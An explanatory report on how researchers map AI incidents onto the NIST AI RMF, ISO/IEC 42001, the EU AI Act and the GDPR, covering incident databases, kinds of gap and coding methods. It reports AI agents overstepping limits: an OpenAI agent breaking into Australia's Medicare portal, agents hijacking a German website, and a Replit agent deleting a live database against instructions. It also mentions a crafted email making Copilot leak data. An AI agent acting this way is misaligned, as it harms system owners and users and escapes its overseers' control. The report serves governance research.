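# Mapping AI Incidents onto Governance Frameworks: Methods, Recurring Gaps and Lessons for Framework Design

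## AI incidents and the frameworks they are mapped onto

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm, for example to people, property or the environment. In incident mapping, researchers take such events from public records and check each one against the provisions of a governance framework, which is a law, a standard or a set of guidelines on how organisations should build and run AI systems. They do this to find out which harms the frameworks cover and which they leave out. The four frameworks that matter most here are the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, the European Union's AI Act, and the GDPR, the EU's older data protection law.

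In June 2026 an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own) developed by OpenAI broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, a government site with data on public health spending. According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), the agent reached both public and non-public files. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said at first that the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). In November he called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

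A researcher who maps this incident asks whether any provision that bound OpenAI in June 2026 required the company to prevent the intrusion or to tell the government about it. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law, Information Age reported. His government has since announced a dedicated AI safety regulator, with penalties for companies that do not notify it quickly of cybersecurity incidents. It has also accepted a recommendation to consider criminal law reform, which could include a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. These plans suggest that such duties were missing, although a government may also legislate because an existing duty was too weak to use.

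A similar event in Europe had a different outcome. OpenAI filed an incident report with EU regulators after a group of its agents took control of a German website earlier in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026). Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the event only after Reuters had reported it. The result of a mapping therefore depends on what the AI system did, where the harm occurred and which rules applied there at the time.

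### What counts as an incident

Three public databases supply most of the raw material, and each has its own definition. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set them side by side. The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects alleged harms and "near harm" events that implicate an AI system and affect people, property or the environment. The AIAAIC Repository (the letters stand for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) covers sudden events that become public, that amount to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and that cause harm or could do so. The third database is the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The monitor draws on news reports and uses the OECD's own definition, under which an AI system's development, use or malfunction must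 lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four results:

- injury or harm to someone's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The main disagreement is over near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. AIID and AIAAIC include them, but the OECD definition of an incident requires actual harm.

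The Medicare breach falls close to that line. It easily fits the AIID definition, at least as a near harm. It fits the OECD definition only if someone can name a harm that occurred. If the agent took no personal information and the direct effects were minor, that depends on whether reading non-public government files is itself a harm to property or a breach of protected rights. The AIAAIC definition requires that the event become public. Only a small circle knew of this one between June and September, so no public database could have included it during those months.

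Researchers also need to check database entries against the database's own definition of an incident. The OECD monitor's entry *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026) concerns a failure of about four hours in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Its AI-generated summary records no harm beyond inconvenience to users. A researcher who treated every entry in the monitor as an incident would count this outage alongside injuries and wrongful arrests.

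The AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident", which triggers a duty to report. It covers four kinds of harm that resemble the OECD's, but most of the thresholds are higher. Harm to health must be fatal or serious, disruption of critical infrastructure must be serious and irreversible, and damage to property or the environment must be serious. Only the infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights has no such qualifier. An event can therefore appear in all three databases without being a serious incident under the Act.

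Sidhu and colleagues also raise the unresolved problem of how to count incidents. If the same failure recurs, or one model harms people in many separate deployments, a database may record one incident or dozens. Any estimate of the percentage of incidents that fall outside the law depends on that choice.

### What each framework governs

Dhiman (2026) argues in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act differ in legal status, in what they govern and in what they mean by risk. Even so, researchers often compare the frameworks as if they were versions of one rulebook.

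NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023. It is guidance, and no organisation has to follow it. Its subject is the work of managing risk over the life of an AI system, which it divides into four functions:

- Govern covers policies, roles and accountability.
- Map covers the system's purpose, its setting and its likely effects.
- Measure covers testing, and monitoring once the system is in use.
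- Manage covers decisions about which risks to treat and how.

Each function breaks down into short numbered statements, called subcategories, that describe a desirable outcome. Govern 4.3, for instance, calls for organisational practices that enable testing, incident identification and information sharing. NIST added a Generative AI Profile in July 2024, with twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions.

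Other laws can give voluntary guidance some legal weight. Colorado's original AI Act recognised the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a defence in court, but the state repealed and replaced that statute in 2026, Dhiman notes. The online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice that a revision is in progress. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A study that matches misinformation incidents to version 1.0 may get a different result with the revised version.

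ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews for AI. Its main clauses follow the same cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting as ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used information security standard. Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives. An accredited body can certify an organisation's management system, typically for three years with annual surveillance audits.

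OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, IBM, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business AWS all hold such certificates, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. A certificate confirms that a company has a process for identifying and managing AI risks, but it does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or rule out misuse of Anthropic's Claude. This complicates mapping, because a certified company can cause an incident while complying with the standard. Compliance depends on whether the company had the required process and followed it, which outsiders can rarely see.

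The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law across the EU. It governs AI systems and the organisations that have a role in supplying or using them, above all the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. How much the Act requires depends on the tier a system belongs to:

- Article 5 prohibits certain practices outright.
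- High-risk systems carry most of the duties. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is on the list in Annex III (recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and others), or if it is a safety component of a product that Annex I covers, such as a medical device.
- Some other systems have duties of transparency under Article 50.
- The remaining systems face almost no requirements.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and cybersecurity. After release, they must also collect and analyse data on the system in use, a duty known as post-market monitoring (Article 72). General-purpose AI models, the large models that underlie products such as ChatGPT, are subject to a separate set of duties whatever their intended purpose. These duties seem most relevant to the behaviour of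 OpenAI's agents.

Under this design, the severity of a harm does not change a system's tier, which matters for incident mapping. Dhiman cites a body of legal criticism that the tier depends mainly on a list drawn up in advance and hardly at all on the measured probability and severity of harm. A tool for ranking job applicants is normally high-risk even if it has never harmed anyone, while a general chatbot that gives a user fatal advice may fall outside the high-risk tier.

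Whether the Act applies also depends on territory. In the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), Article 2 extends the Act to providers that place systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act therefore covers what OpenAI supplies in Europe, but an intrusion into an Australian government server is much harder to bring under the same provisions.

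The GDPR (General Data Protection Regulation, 2016/679) is also binding EU law and governs the processing of personal data, with or without AI. Mapping studies use it because it has applied to companies since 2018, years before any part of the AI Act did, and because many recorded incidents involve faces, medical records or other personal data. It does not apply to incidents that involve no personal data.

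### The AI Act's timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. In 2026 the EU moved the most important of these dates through an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amended timetable is as follows.

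| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Article 5 prohibitions; duties on staff AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; governance bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, including Article 50 on transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | A new Article 5 prohibition on AI systems for sexual abuse imagery; machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
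| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The amendment delayed the Annex III duties by sixteen months from their original date of 2 August 2026. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up supervisory authorities. The delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules for high-risk systems, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. The law firm COBALT notes that the transparency duties in Article 50 still apply from August 2026.

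The post-market monitoring duty in Article 72 is not in the delayed sections, but it binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are delayed. On a plain reading, the duty therefore applies to few systems before December 2027.

Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that once one unit has been lawfully sold, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities are the exception and must comply by a deadline in 2030. A harmful system that a private company bought in 2026 and never redesigned could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely.

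The amendment also changed which systems count as high-risk. Under the recitals, a component now has a "safety function" only if its purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Components meant only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance do not qualify. The amendment also moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, where sector law mostly governs, and the European Commission must write matching AI requirements that apply by August 2028. A study that coded a factory robot accident against the 2024 text would have to recode it. Any study that assumed binding Annex III duties from August 2026 would have to correct its claims about what was in force, though its reading of what the provisions cover may still hold.

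### Crosswalks and incident mappings

A crosswalk is a table that matches the provisions of one framework to those of another. Companies use crosswalks to avoid doing the same paperwork twice. NIST has published one between its framework and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The row for Govern 4.3 lists nine ISO entries, including B.8.3 on external reporting and B.8.4 on communicating incidents.

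The matches in the crosswalk are looser than its format suggests. Govern 6.2 calls for contingency processes to handle failures in high-risk third-party systems. The crosswalk pairs it with two ISO entries, on allocating responsibilities and on suppliers, and neither title mentions contingency or failure. It also pairs B.8.4, on communicating incidents, with a NIST provision about documenting test sets. Dhiman criticizes crosswalks more broadly for suggesting that the frameworks can substitute for one another, when a certificate under a voluntary standard does not amount to compliance with a law.

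An incident mapping compares an event with a text, whereas a crosswalk compares two texts, so their results can differ. A crosswalk may show that two frameworks each have a provision on incident reporting, while a mapping may find that neither provision bound the company whose system caused the damage. Similarly, a researcher who maps an incident to Govern 4.3 cannot use the crosswalk to conclude that ISO/IEC 42001 also covered it without checking the ISO text and the facts about the organisation.

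### Four kinds of gap

A mismatch between an incident and a framework is usually called a "gap". That word can mean several things that call for different remedies, so the following sections use four separate labels. These are this report's own working terms and have no official standing.

| Kind of gap | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | No provision applies to the system, the actor or the kind of harm | An AI agent copies files that contain no personal data, and a researcher checks the event against the GDPR |
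| Force gap | A provision describes the problem but is voluntary or does not yet apply | A credit-scoring system discriminates in late 2026, a year before the Annex III duties begin |
| Performance gap | A provision applied and the organisation did not carry it out | A provider breaks an Article 50 transparency duty in September 2026 |
| Evidence gap | The public record does not show whether the organisation carried out the provision | A company had to keep logs, and nobody outside it knows whether it did |

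A scope gap requires new text, while a force gap may require only a date or a decision that makes guidance compulsory. A performance gap requires enforcement, and new text would not help. An evidence gap requires disclosure, and until that happens any of the other three gaps can go undetected. A study that reports all four as "the framework does not cover this" will recommend new rules where the existing ones were adequate but ignored.

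The same incident can also show a different gap under each framework. For the Medicare breach, the NIST framework has a force gap because nothing obliged OpenAI to follow Govern 4.3, which describes sharing information about incidents. ISO/IEC 42001 is also voluntary, but a company that obtains a certificate must meet the standard's requirements. Here there is an evidence gap, because the public record does not show whether OpenAI had a working procedure for communicating incidents and used it between June and September. The gap under Australian criminal law is harder to label because the government has not released the full report of its review, and Albanese's reply in November left open whether no offence fitted the facts or whether one did and nobody brought a charge.

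## Choosing which incidents to map

A mapping can find a gap only if the sample contains an incident that exposes it. If a researcher leaves out fraud, the results will show no gap in how a framework handles fraud, even if one exists. Incidents are selected first by the people or software compiling a database, and then by the researcher choosing which records to keep. This second step can exclude most of the records. The study of 480 incidents covered in a later section started with 1,365.

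### How cases get into the databases

The term "AI incident" still had no agreed definition in July 2025, as Wei and Heim noted in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The three main databases also differ in who or what applies their definitions.

Anyone can submit a news report or other source to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and a human editor then applies five tests. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, ask editors to confirm that:

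- a specific event took place;
- an AI system is identifiable;
- the system helped to cause the event;
- the harm or near harm went beyond ordinary inconvenience;
- at least one source supports the essential facts.

An alleged harm is enough for inclusion in AIID, because the editors do not judge whether every claim is true. A near harm qualifies only if something outside the system prevented the injury or loss. For example, an event qualifies if a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. AIID therefore holds few cases in which a built-in safeguard worked, so a mapping based on it will reveal a framework's failures more readily than its successes.

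The AIAAIC Repository also accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) describes its scope as wider than AIID's because it includes "controversies" as well as incidents. One entry concerns how Adobe trained its Firefly model. In May 2024 the repository held 905 entries and AIID held 657. However, AIAAIC's definition of an incident requires a sudden event, so harm that builds up slowly fits poorly.

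The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor uses software to select events. A news service called Event Registry groups articles about the same event into clusters. Language models then sort the clusters that concern AI into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. About 1,000 AI-related events go through this process each day, and some 10 to 30 remain. Near misses are classed as hazards, so a researcher who downloads only the incidents will not see them. Events that the press never covered are missing from the monitor.

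*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in AIID, and 9,218 incidents plus 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. The monitor can count one event more than once, because articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry, and follow-up stories often appear months or years later. It also picks up trend pieces that describe no single event. Its higher incident count therefore does not show that it captures six times as much harm.

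Combining the databases adds entries, but the data still depend on journalists because AIID and AIAAIC also draw mainly on news and trade media (Richards, Benn and Zilka, *From Incidents to Insights*, 2025).

### Dates, counting and duplicates

The sampling period limits which kinds of gap can appear. The first provisions of the AI Act began to apply on 2 February 2025, so incidents from 2024 can show scope gaps and force gaps under the Act but not performance gaps.

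AIID's editors use the date of the event if they know it. Otherwise they may use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, a news article, and the rules may have changed by then. The most recent months in any sample are also incomplete, because some events, such as the Medicare breach, come to light long after they happen.

Incidents are especially hard to count when a system harms many people over several years. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, when the harm ended and whether each family's case is a separate incident.

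Mengesha and colleagues had a similar problem when they searched AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The twelve matching entries from 2025 represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases, because some described individuals and others described whole groups of users. A mapping that counts entries gives all twelve the same weight.

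AIID's rules also allow one record for a campaign and another for a single attack within it, so a researcher can count the same harm twice even when using only that database. The risk grows when researchers combine several sources. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 602 candidate records of incidents involving AI agents from 17 kinds of source, and 115 of them, almost one in five, were duplicates. To find the duplicates, they looked for shared identifiers, quotations, vendors, dates and similar titles, and a person reviewed every proposed match.

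Some incident datasets reuse another dataset's reports. The AI Incident Tracker at MIT, for example, uses a language model to relabel AIID's reports, so seeing a finding in both is not independent confirmation.

### Misuse, fraud and copyright

A study of defective systems may reasonably leave out deliberate misuse, since a voice-cloning tool can work exactly as its maker intended when a fraudster uses it. But excluding misuse removes a large share of the incidents in the databases.

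Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, show how large that share can be. They took 499 generative AI incidents from AIID and AIAAIC, and left out the OECD monitor because it is automatically curated and uses a broader definition. Two researchers trained on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and settled disagreements by discussion. For each incident they recorded who suffered, what the harm was and what went wrong.

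Malicious use was the most common failure, with 198 cases, or 40% of the sample. Problematic collection or use of data followed with 86, undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI with 80, and hallucination (false output presented as fact) with 56. An incident could have several failures. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. Hallucination was the most common cause of harm to users.

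An earlier analysis of 639 AI incidents of all kinds, by Velázquez and colleagues, found the reverse, with most harm falling on the person using the system and most of it not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative and older AI. It may also be partly due to method, since Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify their incidents. Li and colleagues also assumed the worst case when a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, so some of the harms they recorded are assumptions. For example, when a chatbot convinced a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the advice had been wrong.

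The five invented incidents below, all set in the EU in November 2026, show what happens when a mapper excludes misuse cases. The question for each is whether the AI Act placed a relevant duty on the person or organisation that caused the harm.

| Incident | Misuse? | Result under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A lender's scoring system rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin | No | Force gap: the high-risk duties begin in December 2027 |
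| A customer loses money after mistaking a company's own chatbot for a human adviser, because the company built in no notice | No | Performance gap: the Article 50 transparency duty already applied |
| A leading developer's AI agent breaks into a hospital network, and outsiders cannot tell whether the developer had assessed that risk | No | Evidence gap: developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess such risks |
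| A man posts a fake video of his neighbour making racist remarks | Yes | Scope gap: the Act places no duty on him |
| A pupil circulates a cloned recording of a teacher | Yes | Scope gap: the Act places no duty on the pupil |

The last two results follow from the Act's definition of a deployer, which excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Two of the five incidents (40%) show a scope gap. Excluding the misuse cases removes that gap from the results and raises each of the other gaps from 20% to 33% of the sample. A reader of the smaller study would conclude that the Act needs earlier dates, better enforcement and more disclosure, but would not learn that it does not cover private users.

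Real samples are harder to classify. A criminal group that makes fake investment videos might count as a deployer with a duty to label deepfakes, in which case the incident would show a performance gap. Even if the researcher excludes misuse cases, a general chatbot that gives dangerous advice may still reveal a scope gap. The type of gap also depends on which party the researcher examines, since the company behind the video tool has its own duty to mark AI-generated content.

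Mappers also have to decide whether to include copyright disputes. AIID's editors normally exclude cases whose only link to AI is the collection of training data. AIAAIC includes some of these disputes, and the OECD definition covers breaches of intellectual property rights. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A mapper who excludes copyright cases therefore loses incidents that could test one of the few duties already in force.

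### What the databases underrepresent

Before a harm can appear in a public database, someone has to detect it, recognise that AI played a part, record it and report it. Mengesha and colleagues describe these steps as a series of filters. Their example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No individual has the money to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

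Credit scoring is on the AI Act's high-risk list. If such cases rarely reach the databases, a sample drawn from the news will contain few of the harms that the Act regulates in most detail. A mapping would then probably understate how much real harm the Act covers.

AIID's definition of an incident is one reason the database contains few slow or diffuse harms. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) called the definition "eventy" and described a backlog of reports that did not meet it. The database now has a separate category, "issues", for risks and patterns without an identifiable event. Studies that find a statistical disparity between groups normally go there, so a researcher who downloads only incidents will miss them.

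Harm to workers is the best-documented example. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched AIID and the OECD monitor on 1 August 2024, focusing on the United States. The OECD monitor's "workers" label returned 600 US incidents from January 2023 onwards. The label covered both people whose jobs AI might replace and people who build AI systems. The monitor had marked 35% of these incidents as future threats, so many of the 600 involved no harm to workers yet. Across all incidents in the monitor, the share marked as future threats was 25%.

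AIID had no such label. Ledford searched the text of its 721 incidents for terms such as "hiring" and "workplace", read the matches and judged that 57 concerned labour. Some search terms were much more reliable than others. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were about labour, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were. Entertainment seemed overrepresented, with heavy coverage of disputes such as the Hollywood strikes.

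These results show that labour harms are hard to find in the databases, but Ledford had no outside count for comparison, so we can't tell from them how many are missing. The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024, after the search, so a new search might give different figures.

Li and colleagues point out that companies have little reason to publicise problems they find and fix during design or testing. People who use AI at work or university without permission also tend to hide it. A mapper will therefore see few cases in which an organisation's internal controls caught a fault early, although much of the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 concerns those controls.

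Atherton and McGregor expect AIID to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting. The OECD monitor may be less biased towards English because it draws on news from around the world and ranks outlets within each country. AIID also depends on a small group of contributors. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.

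### Incidents involving AI agents

General databases do not consistently record what an AI agent was able to do or what triggered it. The Agent Incident Registry is meant to fill that gap, with 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. For each event, Kumar and colleagues note whether the agent itself acted, how the event became public and whether anyone suffered a real consequence.

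Two events from 2025 illustrate the last distinction. A coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, which counts as realised harm. Researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but no customer is known to have been harmed, so the registry lists the event as a demonstration.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
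|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Only 184 of the 487 records involve realised harm, and a mapper testing duties that arise after harm should start with those. The 92 safety failures are also useful, because provisions on cyberattacks do not address an agent that deletes files when no attacker is involved.

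The registry is weaker on whether safeguards worked. For 390 records, the sources don't show how any control performed, so mapping incidents onto duties to install controls would mostly return evidence gaps. The registry also excludes deepfakes, bias audits, disputes over training data and older classifiers that decide eligibility, so a mapping based on it alone cannot find gaps in those areas.

The share of records that involve realised harm depends heavily on which websites published them. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 24% involved realised harm, but this rises to 40% when the ten largest source websites are excluded. Kumar and colleagues searched in English and work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose. A second person reviewed every label but could see the first person's decisions, so there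 is no measure of how often two independent coders would agree.

### Checks for a published sample

A reader can test the sample behind any incident mapping in the following ways:

- Compare the number of incidents collected with the number mapped, and look for a stated reason for each cut.
- Find out whether near misses, hazards and research demonstrations are included. If they are, the study should report them separately from realised harm.
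- Set the incident dates beside the dates on which each provision began to apply.
- Recalculate the main percentages with and without deliberate misuse. If the most common gap changes, the conclusion depends on that choice.
- Find the entry with the most victims and check how the study counted it.
- Look for cases from lending, hiring and public benefits. If there are none, the study has not tested the provisions on those uses.
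- Check for a download date and a list of record numbers. Editors merge and revise entries, and without these details nobody can rebuild the sample.

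## Turning a framework's text into questions an incident can answer

Legislators and standards bodies write provisions as instructions to organisations. An instruction to monitor a system in use, for example, does not specify what an outsider would see if the organisation had followed it. To check incidents against a provision, a researcher therefore has to turn it into a question they could answer from public sources, and decide in advance what to record when those sources don't contain the answer.

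### The coding procedure

A mapping that other people can check goes through six steps:

1. Establish whether the framework applied to this system, this organisation, this place and this date.
2. Choose the provision that best fits the harm, and split it if it contains more than one requirement.
3. Write down what evidence would show that the organisation met the provision, and what would show that it did not.
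4. Rate the incident on a scale that separates "not met" from "unknown".
5. Have a second person rate the same incidents without seeing the first person's ratings.
6. Calculate how far the two agree, and only then settle the disagreements.

Errors at the first step are common and make the later steps worthless. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) ran six scenarios through eight online questionnaire-based tools that claim to tell companies where they stand under the Act. The 48 resulting reports commonly included a risk assessment, but often failed to establish the user's role or what exactly the tool was assessing. A shop that uses a bought-in chatbot has different duties from the company that built it, so a risk label without a role does not show who had to do what.

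The fourth step is difficult because journalists rarely mention the duties a company did carry out. A reporter who writes about a biased hiring tool has no reason to add that the vendor kept proper logs. A workable scale has five ratings:

- **Met:** a source shows that the organisation did what the provision describes.
- **Partly met:** a source shows that it did some of it.
- **Not met:** a source shows that it did not, for example through an admission or a regulator's finding.
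- **Unknown:** the sources do not settle the question.
- **Not applicable:** the provision did not cover the system, the organisation or the harm, or had not yet begun to apply. The coder notes which.

Each rating other than "met" indicates a kind of gap. "Unknown" indicates an evidence gap. "Not met" and "partly met" indicate a performance gap if the provision was binding and a force gap if it was voluntary. "Not applicable" indicates a force gap if the provision had not yet begun to apply, and a scope gap if nothing else in the framework covers the harm. Studies can confuse "unknown" with "not met" even when their scale separates them. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026), which studied 480 incidents, had a category for insufficient evidence but counted incidents with no evidence of monitoring as non-compliant.

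### One incident under four provisions

In an invented case, a software company starts selling a new applicant-ranking tool in the EU in March 2028, and a German retailer uses it. On 10 May a newspaper reports that the tool has been marking down women who took parental leave. The software company confirms the fault and admits it has not contacted the rejected applicants. It holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

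All four frameworks have a provision about telling someone when things go wrong, but the case gets three different ratings.

| Provision | Question for the coder | Rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Did the company report the incident to the German authority in time? | Unknown | Evidence gap |
| NIST, Manage 4.3 | Did the company tell the people affected? | Not met | Force gap |
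| ISO/IEC 42001, control A.8.4 | Did the company have a documented plan for telling users about incidents? | Unknown | Evidence gap |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Did the retailer notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours? | Not applicable | None until the coder has tried other articles |

The AI Act applies because recruitment is on the Annex III list and the tool went on sale after the high-risk duties began. Discrimination against women can infringe EU equality law, so the event probably counts as a serious incident. If so, the provider must report it to the authority of the country where it happened no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. The provider knew by 10 May, so its deadline was 25 May or earlier. A coder working on 20 May might have to wait before rating whether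 the provider met this duty.

The newspaper does not mention a report, but the company may still have filed one, because Article 73 does not require it to publish the report. A statement from the authority or the company would show whether the company filed one. The coder also needs the version of the law that was in force at the time. The European Commission's *Article 73* page marks passages that the Digital Omnibus added or changed.

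NIST's Manage 4.3 contains two requirements. Organisations should communicate incidents to those concerned, including affected communities, and should follow and document processes for tracking, responding to and recovering from incidents. The company's admission shows whether it met the first requirement, but whether it met the second is unknown. A single rating for the whole subcategory would hide that difference.

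The first step also excludes very few incidents here, because NIST (2023) intends the framework for any sector and any use. Almost every incident in a sample will match some NIST subcategory. If a study counts matches, the voluntary framework will therefore seem to cover more incidents than the binding law does.

Control A.8.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a plan for communicating incidents to the system's users, who here include the retailer. The company's certificate shows that an auditor accepted its management system, but the coder would also need to know whether the certificate's scope included this tool. A separate document, the Statement of Applicability, lists the controls the company adopted.

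Even a leaked email showing that nobody warned the retailer would not prove a breach of A.8.4, because the company might have had a plan that an employee failed to follow. The standard allows for such failures in clause 10.2, on nonconformity and corrective action, which requires the organisation to deal with them and address their causes. One incident therefore rarely proves a breach. Three similar incidents with no change in procedure would be much stronger evidence, because they would suggest the company had not taken corrective action.

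Article 33 of the GDPR concerns breaches of security that expose, alter or destroy personal data, which an unfair ranking does not do. If the coder checked only Article 33, the study would report a scope gap that may not exist. Article 22, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means, would fit better if no person reviewed the rankings.

### Measuring agreement

Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, especially if both use one rating most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

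kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders rate 100 incidents as either "unknown" or "not met". Both choose "unknown" for 85 incidents and "not met" for 5. They disagree on the other 10, five in each direction, so they agree on 90% of incidents. But each coder chose "unknown" 90 times, so they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. When most ratings are "unknown", the raw percentage can make weak agreement look strong.

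Legal judgments are hard to make consistently, even from detailed material. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six people with legal training assessed excerpts of technical documentation for compliance with the AI Act, and three of them read each excerpt. Although all six had attended a training session on the relevant articles, their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two coders. The researchers considered this too low for strong conclusions. People who code news reports have less detail to work from, so near-perfect agreement in an incident mapping is a reason to examine how the coders worked.

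Coding every item twice takes a lot of work, but double-coding a random part of the sample is enough to estimate agreement. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), five experts matched 597 test questions for language models to categories from the EU's code of practice, and at least two experts independently labelled a random 20% of the questions. Tao and colleagues also used two annotators but reported only the labels that the two settled on. They calculated no agreement figure because they considered the task small and simple.

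Coders should calculate agreement separately for each question. It is usually easy to tell whether a harm occurred before or after a system's release, and much harder to tell whether the AI Act classes the system as high-risk. An average over both questions would hide poor agreement on the second.

### Why the frameworks do not share a scale

The frameworks differ in legal status, subject and idea of risk, as Dhiman describes. Even a careful table matching one framework's controls to another's does not remove these differences, so a single score for each incident across all the frameworks would obscure them.

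Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a company that follows an officially adopted "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 does not have that status, and Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that the full list of harmonised standards was still unpublished in mid-2026. A coder who rates an AI Act duty "met" because the company holds an ISO certificate makes what Dhiman calls a category error.

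The ISO standard concerns an organisation's processes and the Act concerns particular systems, so they require different evidence. A company-wide policy on data quality may satisfy an ISO control without showing that the training data for one hiring tool met Article 10 of the Act.

The frameworks also treat risk differently. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, although its tiers depend mainly on a list. NIST expects organisations to map and measure risk where they use the system. The ISO vocabulary, as Golpayegani and colleagues point out, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes both good and bad effects and centres on the organisation's own aims.

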